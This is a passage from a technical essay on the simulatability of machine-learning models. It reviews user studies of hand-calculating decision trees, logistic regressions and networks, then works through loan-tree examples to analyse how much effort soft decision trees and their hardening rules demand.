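Slack and colleagues trained the models on four synthetic datasets with two, three or five features. The features had letters for names, so nobody could answer from knowledge of loans or medicine. The researchers had also planned a fifth dataset with ten features, but dropped it when people in the pilot studies took too long.

Participants were given the tree as a flow chart. For the logistic regression, they filled in a worksheet with one line per feature, multiplying across and then adding down. The network's worksheet used the same layout for each unit, with one page per layer. For the last step, the logistic function, the sheet gave a formula that people could type into a search engine. Participants therefore followed written instructions with a calculator at hand, which is easier than starting from a bare list of weights.

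Every question had a yes-or-no answer, and each answer was right for half the inputs, so guessing would be right 50% of the time. In a follow-up question, one feature changed slightly and participants had to give the new output. They could see their earlier calculations but had no blanks for redoing them.

Slack and colleagues analysed the answers of the 930 people who passed a simple addition question and said they had given full effort. The table shows how many of them answered correctly.

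| Model | Original input | Changed input | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decision tree | 717 (77%) | 719 (77%) | 594 (64%) |
| Logistic regression | 592 (64%) | 579 (62%) | 425 (46%) |
| Neural network | 556 (60%) | 499 (54%) | 337 (36%) |

People did clearly better with trees than with either of the other models. On the original input, the difference between the logistic regression and the network was not statistically significant, perhaps because the two worksheets were so alike. On the changed input, people did better with the logistic regression than with the network, where they did no better than chance. This result bears on whether simulating a model amounts to understanding it.

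Slack and colleagues count all three models as simulatable because people beat chance on the original input with each one, which is a low bar. Suppose everyone either calculated correctly or tossed a coin. A score of 60% would then mean only about 20% of people had calculated correctly, because half of the other 80% would have guessed right. The same reasoning gives about 27% for the logistic regression and 54% for the tree. These figures are rough because real mistakes aren't coin tosses, but they suggest that many participants could not reliably run even a model with two to five inputs.

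The size of the networks is somewhat uncertain. Slack and colleagues describe a single hidden layer of three units, but the completed worksheet in their paper has two such layers. The worksheet is probably more reliable because it shows a question as participants saw it. With two inputs, one hidden layer would take 9 multiplications and two would take 18, so participants may have faced twice the work that the description implies.

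### Counting operations

Slack and colleagues compared different types of model on one scale by counting the operations a computer performs during a prediction. They rewrote the prediction code in plain Python and recorded each arithmetic and true-or-false operation as the program ran.

At every node of a tree, the program looks up a value and checks whether the node is a leaf. If it isn't, the program also compares a feature with the threshold. Each comparison on the path therefore accounts for three operations, and the leaf adds two more. For a path of depth *d*, the count is

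$$3d + 2$$

In one of the study's decision trees, the input *a* = −80, *b* = 200 reaches a leaf at depth 5 and takes 17 operations, while *a* = −64, *b* = 115 reaches a leaf at depth 10 and takes 32. For a logistic regression or a neural network, the number of operations is the same for every input.

On all the tasks, people took longer as the number of operations rose. They took much longer to simulate the neural networks than the other models, in some cases over 30 minutes. Slack and colleagues suspect that participants kept going because they feared losing their pay, and that someone without that incentive might give up. They conclude that neural networks are not simulatable when time is short, even though people did better than chance on them.

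Only the trees showed a clear drop in accuracy as the number of operations grew. The logistic regressions and networks covered a narrower range of counts, and the two ranges didn't overlap, so it's hard to separate the effect of the count from that of the model type. Some participants may also have misunderstood the worksheets, which would hide any trend.

With the largest networks, people consistently failed to work out the correct output for both the original and the changed input. Slack and colleagues suggest that people may struggle with models of more than 100 operations. They add that they tested no other type of model with that many operations, because it might have been too large to display, so the difficulty could come from the networks themselves.

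The limit of 100 operations probably does not apply to all models. By the formula above, a tree reaches that number at a depth of about 33. Following 33 comparisons is tedious, but a careful person could probably do it in a few minutes. Tree researchers often cap depth at six levels, which corresponds to only 20 operations.

### New concepts cost more than length

An operation count also leaves out the work of finding the relevant part of a model. Lage, Chen and colleagues studied this in *Human Evaluation of Models Built for Interpretability* (2019) using decision sets, which are collections of independent if-then rules. The order of the rules doesn't matter, unlike in a rule list.

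The rules described the food preferences or medical treatment of invented aliens, so participants could not rely on prior knowledge. In the medical version, a participant read an alien's symptoms, found the rules that applied and named a suitable drug. In other questions, participants judged whether a suggested drug was right, or whether its suitability would change if one symptom were different.

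Lage and colleagues ran six experiments with 150 recruits each. They excluded anyone who didn't answer a full set of practice questions correctly, and six more people who spent over five minutes on a single question. This left 367 of the 900, so the results describe people who were already fairly good at following logical rules.

Three kinds of complexity slowed people down by different amounts:

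- New concepts had the largest effect. A concept here is a combination of conditions that several rules may use. Going from one concept to five added roughly 20 seconds to a response.
- Length mattered less. The number of rules varied from two to ten and the number of terms in a rule's output from two to five, with effects of around 10 seconds. They were statistically significant in only one of the two settings.
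- Repeating the same conditions in more rules added a few seconds at most, and this effect was not significant in either setting.

Each new concept added about six seconds to people's response time, and each extra rule added about one. Some training methods penalise overlap between rules, but Lage and colleagues suggest that limiting new concepts and length would help more.

Giving a concept its own name and definition shortens the rules that use it. Contrary to the researchers' expectations, people were about 8 to 13 seconds slower with named concepts than with the conditions written out in each rule. They may have lost time looking up the definition, or they may prefer one long line to two short ones.

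None of the three kinds of complexity had a clear effect on accuracy. Lage and colleagues had told participants to put accuracy before speed, and they think this is why the difficulty showed up in response times, which they calculated from correct answers only. The effect of complexity may therefore depend on the instructions. People under time pressure might make more mistakes instead of slowing down.

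### Harder operations and errors that spread

Working out a cosine and adding 3 may each count as one operation. A 2020 survey gives some idea of how much they differ in difficulty for people. For *Learning a Formula of Interpretability to Learn Interpretable Formulas*, Virgolin, De Lorenzo and colleagues generated 1,000 formulas from the four arithmetic operations, powers, square roots, sines and cosines. They collected 2,672 answers from 334 people recruited through university departments, Reddit and Twitter.

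Each person answered eight multiple-choice questions with four options. Half of the questions were about a formula's output. One gave the formula

$$\frac{5x_1 + 1}{\cos(x_2 - 3.14)}$$

with *x*₁ = 8 and *x*₂ = 6.28. The top comes to 41 and the cosine of 3.14 is almost exactly −1, so the closest option is −41. The other four questions were about a formula's general behaviour, such as whether its output stays within limits as one variable changes. People also rated their confidence in each answer.

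The researchers multiplied the share of correct answers by the average confidence to get a score for each kind of formula. They then fitted a linear model that predicts this score, as a percentage, from four properties:

$$79.1 - 0.2\,\ell - 0.5\,n_o - 3.4\,n_{na} - 4.5\,n_c$$

Here ℓ is the total number of variables, constants and operations, and *nₒ* is the number of operations. *nₙₐ* is the number of non-arithmetic operations, such as cosines and square roots, and *n꜀* is the number of times one of these directly contains another. Adding 3 to a formula introduces one constant and one operation, which lowers the predicted score by 0.9 points. Taking the cosine of the formula lowers it by 4.1 points, or by 8.6 if the cosine directly contains a square root.

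These weights only approximate the effort of working out an output. The score combines calculation with questions about general behaviour and with people's confidence. The linear model, based on 73 groups of similar formulas, accounts for only about half of the variation in that score. Still, the weights differ enough to show that a plain operation count is misleading for models with exponentials.

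People working through Slack and colleagues' worksheets could have skipped calculating the exponential, because the logistic function's output is above 0.5 exactly when the total fed into it is above 0.

Mistakes are another reason why long calculations fail. If a person gets each operation right 99% of the time, and mistakes are independent, the chance of finishing without one is 84% for 17 operations, 72% for 32 and 37% for 100. But the effect of the same mistake on the prediction can vary greatly between models.

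In the loan tree, someone who wrongly decides that an income of 42 is below 40 takes the other branch and reads off a default probability of 0.70 instead of 0.10. A small error in the logistic regression changes the prediction less. Someone who calculates the debt term as 1.9 instead of 1.8 gets a probability of 0.33 instead of 0.31.

In a network, errors pass from one layer to the next but can also disappear before the final answer. On the worksheet with inputs of −85 and −17, suppose the person loses a sign and writes the first product as −205.7 instead of 205.7. The first unit then becomes 0 instead of 206.54. The totals in the second hidden layer change to −0.83, −10.52 and −4.51, which all still become 0, so the final answer is "No" as before. A person can therefore make a mistake on this sheet and still get the right answer, and the 60% success rate for networks may include people who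 did.

### Measuring time and size on a computer

Studies with people are slow and expensive, so Kohler, Delfosse and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Interpretable Reinforcement Learning by Distilling Policies into Programs*, looked for measurements a computer can make instead. In reinforcement learning, a program learns from rewards which actions to take, for example in a game. The resulting model, called a policy, chooses an action for each situation.

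Kohler and colleagues use one proxy for each of Lipton's two subtypes of simulatability. They use the time a computer needs to choose one action to represent the effort of working through a prediction, and the program's size in bytes to represent the effort of reading the whole policy.

Both measurements depend on how someone has written the program. A computer can process a whole layer of a network in one fast operation on a list of numbers, which a person with a pencil can't do. Kohler and colleagues therefore rewrite each policy as plain Python code that performs its operations one after another, a step they call unfolding. For a task in which a car has to get up a hill, one unfolded policy computes three weighted sums from the car's position *p* and velocity *v*:

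$$y_0 = 0.969p - 30.830v + 0.575$$

$$y_1 = -0.205p + 22.592v - 0.63$$

$$y_2 = -0.763p + 8.237v + 0.054$$

The policy picks the action with the largest sum. At a position of −0.5 and a velocity of 0.01, the sums are −0.22, −0.30 and 0.52, so it picks the third action. A person could follow the same lines of code with a calculator.

Unfolding changed the results considerably. Before unfolding, policies of the same type had almost the same measurements even when their numbers of parameters differed greatly. This would contradict earlier studies in which people found that a tree's size affects how interpretable it is.

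Kohler and colleagues created the policies they measured by training simpler models to imitate large neural networks that already performed well. This produced roughly 40,000 policies, of which 35,000 were for simple control tasks, 5,000 for simulated robots and 400 for Atari games. The policies included linear models, ordinary trees, trees with oblique splits (tests on a weighted sum of several features) and small neural networks. The trees had between 4 and 128 nodes, and the largest networks had two hidden layers of 16 units.

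On the control tasks, trees were better than networks when measured by time. When measured by program size, which also counts the nodes a tree skips during a prediction, networks could be better than trees with a similar number of parameters. No type of policy gave the best balance between performance and interpretability on every task. A network did best at landing a simulated spacecraft, and a tree at Pong.

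No one has tested the proxies directly against people. Kohler and colleagues support them by showing that they lead to conclusions similar to those of earlier user studies and Lipton's argument about large trees and compact networks. But agreement on which type of model is easier to simulate is little evidence of how much easier it is. A processor multiplies two decimals almost as quickly as it compares them, while a person may take many times as long to multiply them. Computer time therefore probably understates the advantage of trees over networks for someone working by hand.

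A policy also makes many predictions in a row, unlike a loan model, so a person following one full game would have to repeat the calculation at every step. Kohler and colleagues also added up the computer time over whole episodes and found the same trade-offs between performance and interpretability.

### Studies from 2025 and 2026

Few recent experiments have asked people to carry out a model's calculations. Qian and Zhao (2025), in *Interpret Policies in Deep Reinforcement Learning using SILVER with RL-Guided Labeling*, gave 30 people trained in reinforcement learning a decision tree that imitates a network playing Ms. Pac-Man. Participants received feature values for four game situations and had to work out the tree's action in each. Qian, Guo and Zhao (2026), in *ReShap*, report the same kind of test with 50 participants.

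The task is true hand simulation, but it is short. In one question, feature 12 is 6,892.5, feature 4 is 765.0 and feature 2 is 6,187.5. Each value is below its threshold in the 2025 tree (14,173.3, 2,304.7 and 6,694.6, respectively), so the answer is action 7. The features come from a neural network and have no clear meaning, but a person can compare the numbers without knowing what they represent.

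It is unclear which tree the 2026 test used. Qian and colleagues state that they based the questions on the tree printed in *ReShap*, but the questions give values in the thousands for features 2, 4 and 12, which match the 2025 tree. The worked path through the *ReShap* tree tests features 13, 7 and 11 against thresholds of about 0.8, 2 and 20. Both studies used a single tree and no other type of model, so they can't show whether trees are easier to simulate than other models. The researchers call for tests with more varied models.

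*Interpretability-by-Design with Accurate Locally Additive Models and Conditional Feature Effects* (2026) reports a related experiment in which 25 people read the curves of an additive model to estimate how much each feature contributed and how the prediction would change with a new input. They answered five warm-up questions with 83.2% accuracy. Reading a curve and adding up contributions is close to hand simulation, although the participants didn't have to calculate complete predictions.

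Other recent work uses similar terms with a different meaning or doesn't test people. In *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?* (2026), "forward simulation" means guessing a classifier's output from a heatmap over a time series, which is anticipation. *Interpretable reinforcement learning with decision-tree pruning* (2026) uses the number of leaves as a proxy for interpretability and says controlled user studies are still needed.

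There appears to be no published experiment in which people were asked to simulate a soft tree or an ensemble by hand. The closest work on ensembles is *Cluster-Based Random Forest Visualization and Interpretation* (2025), in which two experts thought aloud while exploring a visual tool for random forests (ensembles of many trees). Their tasks included finding the most important features and explaining how the model recognises a certain class, but not calculating an output. *Learning Optimal Fair Classification Trees* (2022) argues plausibly, but without measuring it, that a forest of 100 trees is low in simulatability because a person can't keep track of so many combined decisions.

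The effort of simulating soft trees and ensembles therefore has to be estimated from the calculations they require. The results above suggest counting multiplications and exponentials separately from comparisons, because a single total would hide most of the difference between a hard tree and a soft one.

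## Soft trees: following every path at once

A soft tree is built like an ordinary decision tree, but it divides each input among all the branches instead of choosing one. In a soft version of the loan tree, an applicant with an income of 42 goes mostly down the high-income branch and partly down the low-income one, because 42 is just above the threshold of 40. Every leaf contributes to the prediction in proportion to the share of the applicant that reaches it.

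### Reasons for softening a tree

Hard trees can treat nearly identical cases very differently. The loan tree gives an applicant with a debt of 18 a default probability of 0.70 if they earn 39.9, and 0.10 if they earn 40.1. *A Study on Mitigating Hard Boundaries of Decision-Tree-based Uncertainty Estimates* (Gerber, Jöckel and Kläs, 2022) describes the same problem in trees that estimate how likely a pedestrian detector is to be wrong. A hard tree's estimate can jump when the pedestrian's distance from the camera changes from 14.9 to 15.1 metres, although one would expect the probability of error to rise gradually with distance.

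The other reason to use a soft tree is that it can be trained by gradient descent, the standard way to train neural networks. Gradient descent repeatedly makes small changes to the parameters in the direction that reduces the model's errors, and finding that direction requires calculating how the output responds to a small change. If the loan tree's income threshold moves from 40 to 40.1, the applicant with an income of 42 still gets 0.10, so gradient descent has no basis for adjusting the threshold. Traditional methods instead choose the best test one node at a time, but as Marton explains, a choice that looks best at one node can lead to a worse tree overall. In a soft tree, every small change to a threshold slightly changes the output, so gradient descent can adjust all the nodes and leaves together.

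The idea goes back to the hierarchical mixtures of experts that Jordan and Jacobs described in 1994. In these models, each leaf is an "expert" with its own prediction, and the nodes above it set how much that prediction counts. Irsoy, Yıldız and Alpaydın introduced a model called a "soft decision tree" in 2012. They used gradient descent and added nodes as long as the error on held-out data fell.

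Later papers disagree about whom to credit for soft trees. *End-to-end Feature Selection Approach for Learning Skinny Trees* (Ibrahim, Behdin and Mazumder, 2024) credits Jordan and Jacobs, while *Variational Boosted Soft Trees* (Cinquin, Rukat and colleagues, 2023) credits Irsoy and colleagues. Cinquin and colleagues also point out that the two models have the same architecture. The models differ mainly in training, since Jordan and Jacobs used an algorithm that estimates which expert is responsible for each training case.

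Some hard trees already divide a case between branches when one of its values is missing. C4.5, a tree-building program that Quinlan published in 1993, sends such a case down every branch, weighted by the share of training cases that took each one. Suppose the lender doesn't know an applicant's income, and 60% of past applicants earned more than 40. With a debt of 18, the applicant reaches leaf C with a weight of 0.6 and leaf B with 0.4, so the prediction is 0.6 × 0.10 + 0.4 × 0.70 = 0.34. A soft tree divides every case like this, even when all the values are known.

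### Gates, path probabilities and the loan example

Each node of a soft tree has a gate, a function that sets what fraction of the input goes each way. To soften the loan tree, replace each comparison with the gate

$$g(x) = \sigma\left(\frac{x - \text{threshold}}{4}\right)$$

where *x* is the income or the debt and σ is the logistic function. The result is the fraction that goes down the "yes" branch, for values above the threshold, and the rest goes down the "no" branch. A value exactly at the threshold gives 0.5. A value 4 above it gives 0.73, and one 8 above it gives 0.88.

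For the applicant with an income of 42 and a debt of 18, the three gates are:

- Income above 40: σ(2/4) = 0.622.
- Debt above 20, in the high-income branch: σ(−2/4) = 0.378.
- Debt above 5, in the low-income branch: σ(13/4) = 0.963.

The soft tree gives the low-income branch a weight of 0.378 for this applicant, so its prediction also depends on the last test, which the hard tree skipped.

A leaf's path probability is the product of the fractions along the path from the root to that leaf. The prediction multiplies each leaf's value *v* by its path probability *P* and adds the results:

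$$f(x) = \sum_{\text{leaves } \ell} P_\ell(x)\, v_\ell$$

| Leaf | Fractions along the path | Path probability | Leaf value | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.378 × 0.037 | 0.014 | 0.30 | 0.004 |
| B | 0.378 × 0.963 | 0.363 | 0.70 | 0.254 |
| C | 0.622 × 0.622 | 0.387 | 0.10 | 0.039 |
| D | 0.622 × 0.378 | 0.235 | 0.50 | 0.118 |

The path probabilities add up to 1, apart from rounding, and the contributions add up to 0.415. The hard tree gave this applicant 0.10. A lender who refuses anyone above 0.25 would therefore approve the applicant with the hard tree and refuse them with the soft one. (Training would fit the leaf values to the gates, so a real soft tree would probably differ less from its hard counterpart than this one, which simply reuses the old values.)

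The soft tree does remove the jumps. With a debt of 18, its prediction is 0.471 for an income of 39.9 and 0.465 for an income of 40.1. For the applicant with an income of 42, increasing the debt from 18 to 21 raises the soft tree's prediction from 0.415 to 0.464, while the hard tree's prediction jumps from 0.10 to 0.50.

The number 4 in the gates, called the temperature, sets how soft the tree is. With a temperature of 1, the same applicant gets 0.214, which is low enough for approval. With a temperature of 0.25, the gates are so sharp that the prediction is 0.100, the same as the hard tree's to three decimals. A person checking a prediction therefore needs the temperature as well as the thresholds and leaf values. Lowering the temperature doesn't reduce the number of gates to calculate.

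### How the work grows with depth

A hard tree with *d* levels of tests takes at most *d* comparisons. A soft tree of the same depth, with every branch fully grown, has 2^*d* − 1 gates and 2^*d* leaves, and each of them affects the prediction:

| Depth | Comparisons in a hard tree | Gates in a soft tree | Leaf terms in a soft tree |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
| 4 | 4 | 15 | 16 |
| 6 | 6 | 63 | 64 |
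| 8 | 8 | 255 | 256 |

A person can do fewer multiplications by starting at the leaves. In the low-income branch, leaves A and B combine to 0.30 + 0.963 × (0.70 − 0.30) = 0.685. In the high-income branch, leaves C and D combine to 0.10 + 0.378 × (0.50 − 0.10) = 0.251. The income gate then combines these results, giving 0.685 + 0.622 × (0.251 − 0.685) = 0.415. Once the gate values are known, this takes three multiplications instead of eight. But the person still has to work out every gate, and each one contains an exponential.

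With this method, each node takes about eight operations, five for the gate and three to combine the branches. A soft tree of depth 3 needs 56 operations and one of depth 4 needs 120. Slack and colleagues suggested that people may struggle at 100. They derived that limit from neural networks, which also consist of multiplications and additions, so it probably applies better to soft trees than to hard ones.

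If each node takes 30 seconds with a calculator, a soft tree of depth 5 takes about 15 minutes, and one of depth 8 takes just over two hours. A hard tree of depth 8 takes 40 seconds at five seconds per comparison.

Mistakes also become more likely. A person who gets each operation right 99% of the time has a 30% chance of completing a soft tree of depth 4 without an error, and almost no chance at depth 8. But small mistakes usually matter less than in a hard tree, where one wrong comparison leads to a different leaf. Someone who writes 0.93 instead of 0.963 for the debt gate in the low-income branch gets a prediction of 0.410 instead of 0.415, because only part of the applicant's weight goes through that gate.

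Cinquin and colleagues acknowledge that soft trees take more computation than hard ones because every leaf must be evaluated. They add that a shallow soft tree can match a deep hard tree in practice, citing the 2012 work by Irsoy and colleagues. This helps a person working by hand only if the soft tree is very shallow. A soft tree of depth 3 has seven gates to evaluate, about as many as the comparisons needed for one prediction in a hard tree of depth 7. A soft tree of depth 5 has 31, more than the comparisons needed for one prediction in almost any hard tree that people would call interpretable.

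A different gate can also reduce the work. The logistic function never reaches exactly 0 or 1, so every branch receives some weight. Ibrahim and colleagues also consider polynomial gates, which become exactly 0 or 1 once the input is far enough from the boundary. If the debt gates in the loan example reached 1 at 10 above the threshold, a debt of 18 would give leaf A no weight, so a person could skip it. In a deeper tree, one such gate can remove a whole branch. Polynomial gates also need only multiplication and addition, whereas the logistic function needs an exponential. But the amount of work then depends on the case, and an applicant close to several thresholds may still reach most of the leaves.

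### Oblique splits

The gates in the loan example use one feature each, but most soft trees use oblique splits, where each gate applies the logistic function to a weighted sum of several features, usually all of them. Each node is then a logistic regression with its own weights and can separate groups along a sloping line in one step, but calculating it takes one multiplication per feature.

Marton compares two trees trained on CartPole, a simulated task in which a cart has to move left or right to keep a pole upright. The model receives four numbers: the cart's position and velocity, and the pole's angle and angular velocity. The root of the hard tree checks whether the pole's angular velocity is at most −0.800. The root of the soft tree calculates

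$$\sigma(-1.14s_0 - 0.30s_1 + 0.94s_2 + 0.11s_3 + 0.99)$$

Suppose the four values are 0.1, 0.5, 0.05 and −0.9. The hard tree tests only the last one, which is below −0.800, and that determines the next node. For the soft tree, the weighted sum is −0.114 − 0.150 + 0.047 − 0.099 + 0.99 = 0.674, which gives a gate of 0.66. A person must still follow both branches, with shares of 0.66 and 0.34.

The comparison first appeared in *Mitigating Information Loss in Tree-Based Reinforcement Learning via Direct Optimization* (2024), which reduced the soft tree to a depth of 4 to fit it in a figure. The experiments used a depth of 7, which gives the tree 127 gates. The weighted sums alone then take 508 multiplications per step, or 254,000 over a full game of 500 steps.

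Two differences between the trees are mixed together in this comparison, because a tree can have oblique splits without being soft. The next table separates them for trees of depth 8 with ten features:

| Tree | Comparisons | Multiplications or divisions before the logistic function or comparison | Exponentials | Leaf values used |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hard, one feature per node | 8 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
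| Hard, oblique | 8 | 80 | 0 | 1 |
| Soft, one feature per node | 0 | 255 | 255 | 256 |
| Soft, oblique | 0 | 2,550 | 255 | 256 |

A person could work through the hard oblique tree by hand in perhaps 15 minutes. The soft oblique tree would take most of a working day, even at ten seconds per multiplication and without counting the exponentials.

Using fewer features shortens the weighted sums. Ibrahim and colleagues train ensembles of soft trees with a penalty that removes a feature from every node at once, and report models that use between 1.5 and 620 times fewer features without losing accuracy. If only two of the ten features remained, the last tree in the table would need 510 multiplications instead of 2,550, but it would still need all 255 exponentials.

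### Frosst and Hinton's tree for handwritten digits

In *Distilling a Neural Network Into a Soft Decision Tree*, Frosst and Hinton (2017) used soft trees to explain what neural networks do. They argued that a hidden unit in the middle of a network is hard to understand on its own because its effect depends on all the other units in its layer. A decision tree makes a short sequence of choices, each based directly on the input, but it usually predicts new cases less accurately than a network. They therefore trained a soft tree to imitate a network.

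The tree has oblique gates. For images, each gate has one weight per pixel, and these weights form a picture called a filter. Each leaf stores a fixed probability for every class, computed by applying softmax to learned numbers. Frosst and Hinton jokingly call the leaves "bigots" because each one gives the same answer for every input. The input affects only how much each leaf counts toward the prediction.

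During training, some gates got stuck sending almost everything to one side, where the logistic function is nearly flat and gradient descent makes little progress. Frosst and Hinton added a penalty for gates that, on average, used one side much more than the other. They weakened the penalty further down the tree, where a node may only have to separate two classes of unequal size.

Frosst and Hinton tested a tree of depth 8 on MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digit images. The tree reached at most 94.45% accuracy when trained on the correct labels alone, while a neural network reached 99.21%. They then trained the tree on a mixture of the correct labels and the network's probabilities, a technique called distillation. These probabilities contain more information than the labels, such as how much a 3 resembles an 8. The distilled tree reached 96.76%, about halfway between the other two.

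Distillation also improved accuracy on two other datasets. On positions from the game Connect Four, a depth-8 tree improved from 78.63% to 80.60%. On letters described by numerical attributes, a depth-9 tree improved from 78.0% to 81.0%, still far below the 95.9% of the networks it was trained to imitate.

A soft tree can answer by averaging over all the leaves, as in the loan example, or by using only the leaf with the highest path probability. Frosst and Hinton found that averaging was marginally more accurate, but they chose the single leaf because explaining the average would involve the filters at every node, and the number of filters grows exponentially with depth. Explaining one answer from the MNIST tree would take 255 filters with averaging, compared with eight for a single leaf.

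Eight filters are few enough to look at. In a smaller tree of depth 4, one node near the bottom only has to distinguish 3s from 8s, and its filter responds to the two places where extra strokes would close a 3 into an 8. The first filter of the Connect Four tree separates games with pieces at the edges of the board from games with pieces in the centre. A person can learn something about the model by looking at these filters, without doing any arithmetic.

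The pictures make the tree easier to understand, but a person still can't simulate it by hand. An MNIST image has 784 pixels, so applying even eight filters takes 6,272 multiplications. Averaging over the whole tree needs 199,920 for the gates alone, which at ten seconds each would be more than three weeks of nonstop work.

### Many paths and leaves that mean little alone

According to Marton, soft trees are harder to interpret than hard trees with one feature per node because a person has to consider several paths at once. They also can't read a leaf's output directly, because the path probabilities determine how much that output counts.

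Because a soft tree follows many paths, no if-then rule explains its prediction. The hard tree predicts 0.10 for the loan applicant because their income is above 40 and their debt is 20 or less, while the soft tree's 0.415 depends on all four combinations of income and debt. *Neural Prototype Trees for Interpretable Fine-grained Image Recognition* (2020) gives the same reason for preferring hard trees, and converts its soft trees into hard ones after training.

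The leaf values can mislead even someone who can do the arithmetic. In a hard tree, the 0.10 at leaf C can be the share of past applicants at that leaf who defaulted. In a soft tree, every past applicant belongs partly to every leaf, so the number doesn't describe a separate group. More than 60% of the loan applicant's predicted risk comes from leaf B, the leaf for low incomes and high debts, even though the applicant earns more than 40.

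A soft tree may have leaf values that it never predicts for anyone. With logistic gates, every prediction is a weighted average of all the leaves, so it lies strictly between the lowest and highest leaf values. To predict a probability of 0.10 for very safe applicants, the tree's lowest leaf value must be below 0.10, perhaps 0.05. A person who reads that leaf alone might think the model predicts 0.05 for some applicants, but its predictions are always higher.

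### How deep a soft tree can be

Gerber and colleagues are more optimistic about soft trees. They compared hard trees with several smoother alternatives, including fuzzy trees, which also divide a case among branches but use straight-line functions instead of the logistic function. In one example, a distance of 8.76 belongs half to the first branch, half to the second and not at all to the third. A case usually goes down two branches at each node, so a person may have to consider 2^*h* leaves in a fuzzy tree of height *h*. Gerber and colleagues nevertheless write that interpretability is "still feasible" at a height of roughly 5 to 8, and they consider soft trees similarly interpretable.

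Their soft trees were simpler than most because they allowed only one feature per node. They thought that using all the features in each gate would strongly impede interpretation. Even so, they rated soft and fuzzy trees one step below hard trees for interpretability, though they didn't ask anyone to interpret the trees and the ratings are their own judgement. The smoother estimates were also less accurate in their pedestrian test, where the mean squared error was 0.122 for the hard tree, 0.136 for the fuzzy tree and 0.162 for the soft tree.

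Moayyedi and Yang (2026), in *Interpretable Deep Reinforcement Learning for Element-level Bridge Life-cycle Optimization*, reach nearly the opposite conclusion about a soft tree in the same range of depths. They write that the soft tree and the neural network they tested offer "little to none" in interpretability. They wanted rules for bridge maintenance that engineers could read and audit, and first tested different models on artificial data with two features and four classes. The soft tree had 63 gates, 64 leaves and 445 parameters, with a depth of 6 counted in tests. It classified 90.35% of test cases correctly, compared with 57.10% for a hard tree with one feature per node, 59.75% for a hard oblique tree and 97.80% for the neural network.

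They didn't test this with people either. The hard trees also had at most 15 internal nodes, so part of the accuracy gap may come from size. But counting the calculations supports their view, because the soft tree is about as much work by hand as the neural network. Even when a person combines the leaves from the bottom up, the soft tree takes 378 multiplications and 63 exponentials to score the four classes. The network, with two hidden layers of 18 units, takes 432 multiplications, and no exponentials if its units use ReLU.

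The two judgements are easier to reconcile if interpreting a tree doesn't require calculating its output. A person can inspect 63 gates with one meaningful feature each and see roughly which conditions raise the risk. Calculating an exact prediction by hand would take about half an hour at 30 seconds per node. A lawyer with one disputed decision might have time for that, but a nurse at a bedside would not.

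Very shallow soft trees avoid most of these problems, but a simpler model may predict about as well. *Soft Decision Tree classifier* (Shamir, 2025) presents soft trees of depth 3 as explainable and draws them with the largest weights at each node. The drawing can show which features matter most, but a person needs all the weights to reproduce the output. On simulated data with up to 500 features, the soft trees generally did better than logistic regression. On seven clinical datasets, Shamir measured how often a model ranks a randomly chosen patient with the condition above one without it. The averages were 0.83 for a hard tree of depth 3, 0.87 for the soft tree and 0.88 for logistic regression. Calculating a patient's risk by hand would take seven weighted sums with the soft tree and one with logistic regression.

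## Reading a soft tree as a single path, and what that loses

A soft tree is much easier to work through by hand if only one of its paths counts. Hardening a soft tree means replacing it with a tree that sends each input down a single path to a single leaf. The hardened tree is a different model and can give different answers.

### Two rules for choosing the path

*Neural Prototype Trees for Interpretable Fine-grained Image Recognition* tests the two common rules for hardening a soft tree. The top-leaf rule picks the leaf with the greatest path probability, as Frosst and Hinton did with their digit tree. The greedy rule starts at the root and takes the likelier branch at each node.

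The rules usually pick the same leaf, but not always. Suppose the root sends 0.55 of an input to the right and 0.45 to the left. The right-hand node splits its share evenly, so each of its leaves gets 0.275. The left-hand node sends 0.95 of its share to one leaf, which gets about 0.43. The greedy rule goes right at the root and ends at a leaf with 0.275, while the top-leaf rule picks the leaf with 0.43.

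This also happens in the soft loan tree, for an applicant with an income of 42 and a debt of 19. The greedy rule leads to leaf C and a default probability of 0.10. The top-leaf rule picks leaf B, which has slightly more weight than C (0.366 against 0.350), and gives 0.70. The soft tree itself predicts 0.431.

The greedy rule takes far less work because the person evaluates only one gate per level and computes no exponentials. The logistic function is above 0.5 exactly when its input is above 0, so the sign of the input is enough to choose a branch. If each gate uses one feature, the person only compares that feature with a threshold, so the greedy version of the soft loan tree is the original hard tree. The temperature doesn't affect the path, because dividing the input by a positive number doesn't change its sign.

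To apply the top-leaf rule, a person needs the actual path probabilities, and therefore the exponentials and the temperature. In a tree of depth 8, they may have to evaluate anywhere from 8 to all 255 gates. They can save work by following the greedy path first and writing down the path probability of each rejected branch. A leaf can't have a higher path probability than the branch it is on, so they can ignore any rejected branch with a lower one than the leaf they have reached.

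How much this helps depends on how unevenly the gates split their input. If every gate on the greedy path sends 0.9 of its input along the path, the final leaf has a weight of 0.43 and no rejected branch has more than 0.1, so the person only has to work out those eight gates. If every gate sends only 0.6, the final leaf has a weight of 0.017, and the person also has to search seven of the eight rejected branches, because each has more weight than that leaf.

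The path can also be chosen at random. *A 65 nm Trustworthy Hypoglycemia Forecasting Engine Achieving 11.3 nJ per Inference* (2026), which describes a chip for predicting low blood sugar, treats each gate value as the probability of taking that branch. Averaging many random paths approximates the soft tree's output without evaluating every leaf. For the loan applicant with a debt of 18, a single run gives 0.10, 0.30, 0.50 or 0.70, and it takes about 28 runs to bring the typical error down to 0.05. That suits a chip better than a person, who can work out the three gates exactly in much less time.

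### A path that produces the output and a path that only illustrates it

Some models use the single path to produce their output, so a person who follows it simulates the real model. In others, the soft tree combines all its leaves, and a diagram only highlights the most likely path. Following that path does not simulate the model. For the loan applicant with a debt of 18, the diagram would highlight the path to leaf C, which has a value of 0.10, but the soft tree predicts 0.415.

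The trees in *POETREE* (Pace, Chan and van der Schaar, 2022) imitate doctors' decisions, such as whether to order a brain scan at a patient's next visit. Each tree outputs the answer stored at its most probable leaf, so a person who follows the single path to that leaf has the model's actual prediction. Finding that leaf also requires the results from the patient's earlier visits, because the tree passes a summary of the patient's history from one visit to the next.

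The training method makes it more reasonable to rely on one leaf. Pace and colleagues measure each leaf's error separately and weight it by the leaf's path probability, so a leaf that often gets a lot of weight has to predict well by itself. If training measured only the error of the weighted average, the leaves could compensate for one another's errors. Suppose the correct probability is 0.4, and two leaves predict 0 and 1 with weights of 0.6 and 0.4. Their weighted average is correct, but the leaves alone are off by 0.4 and 0.6.

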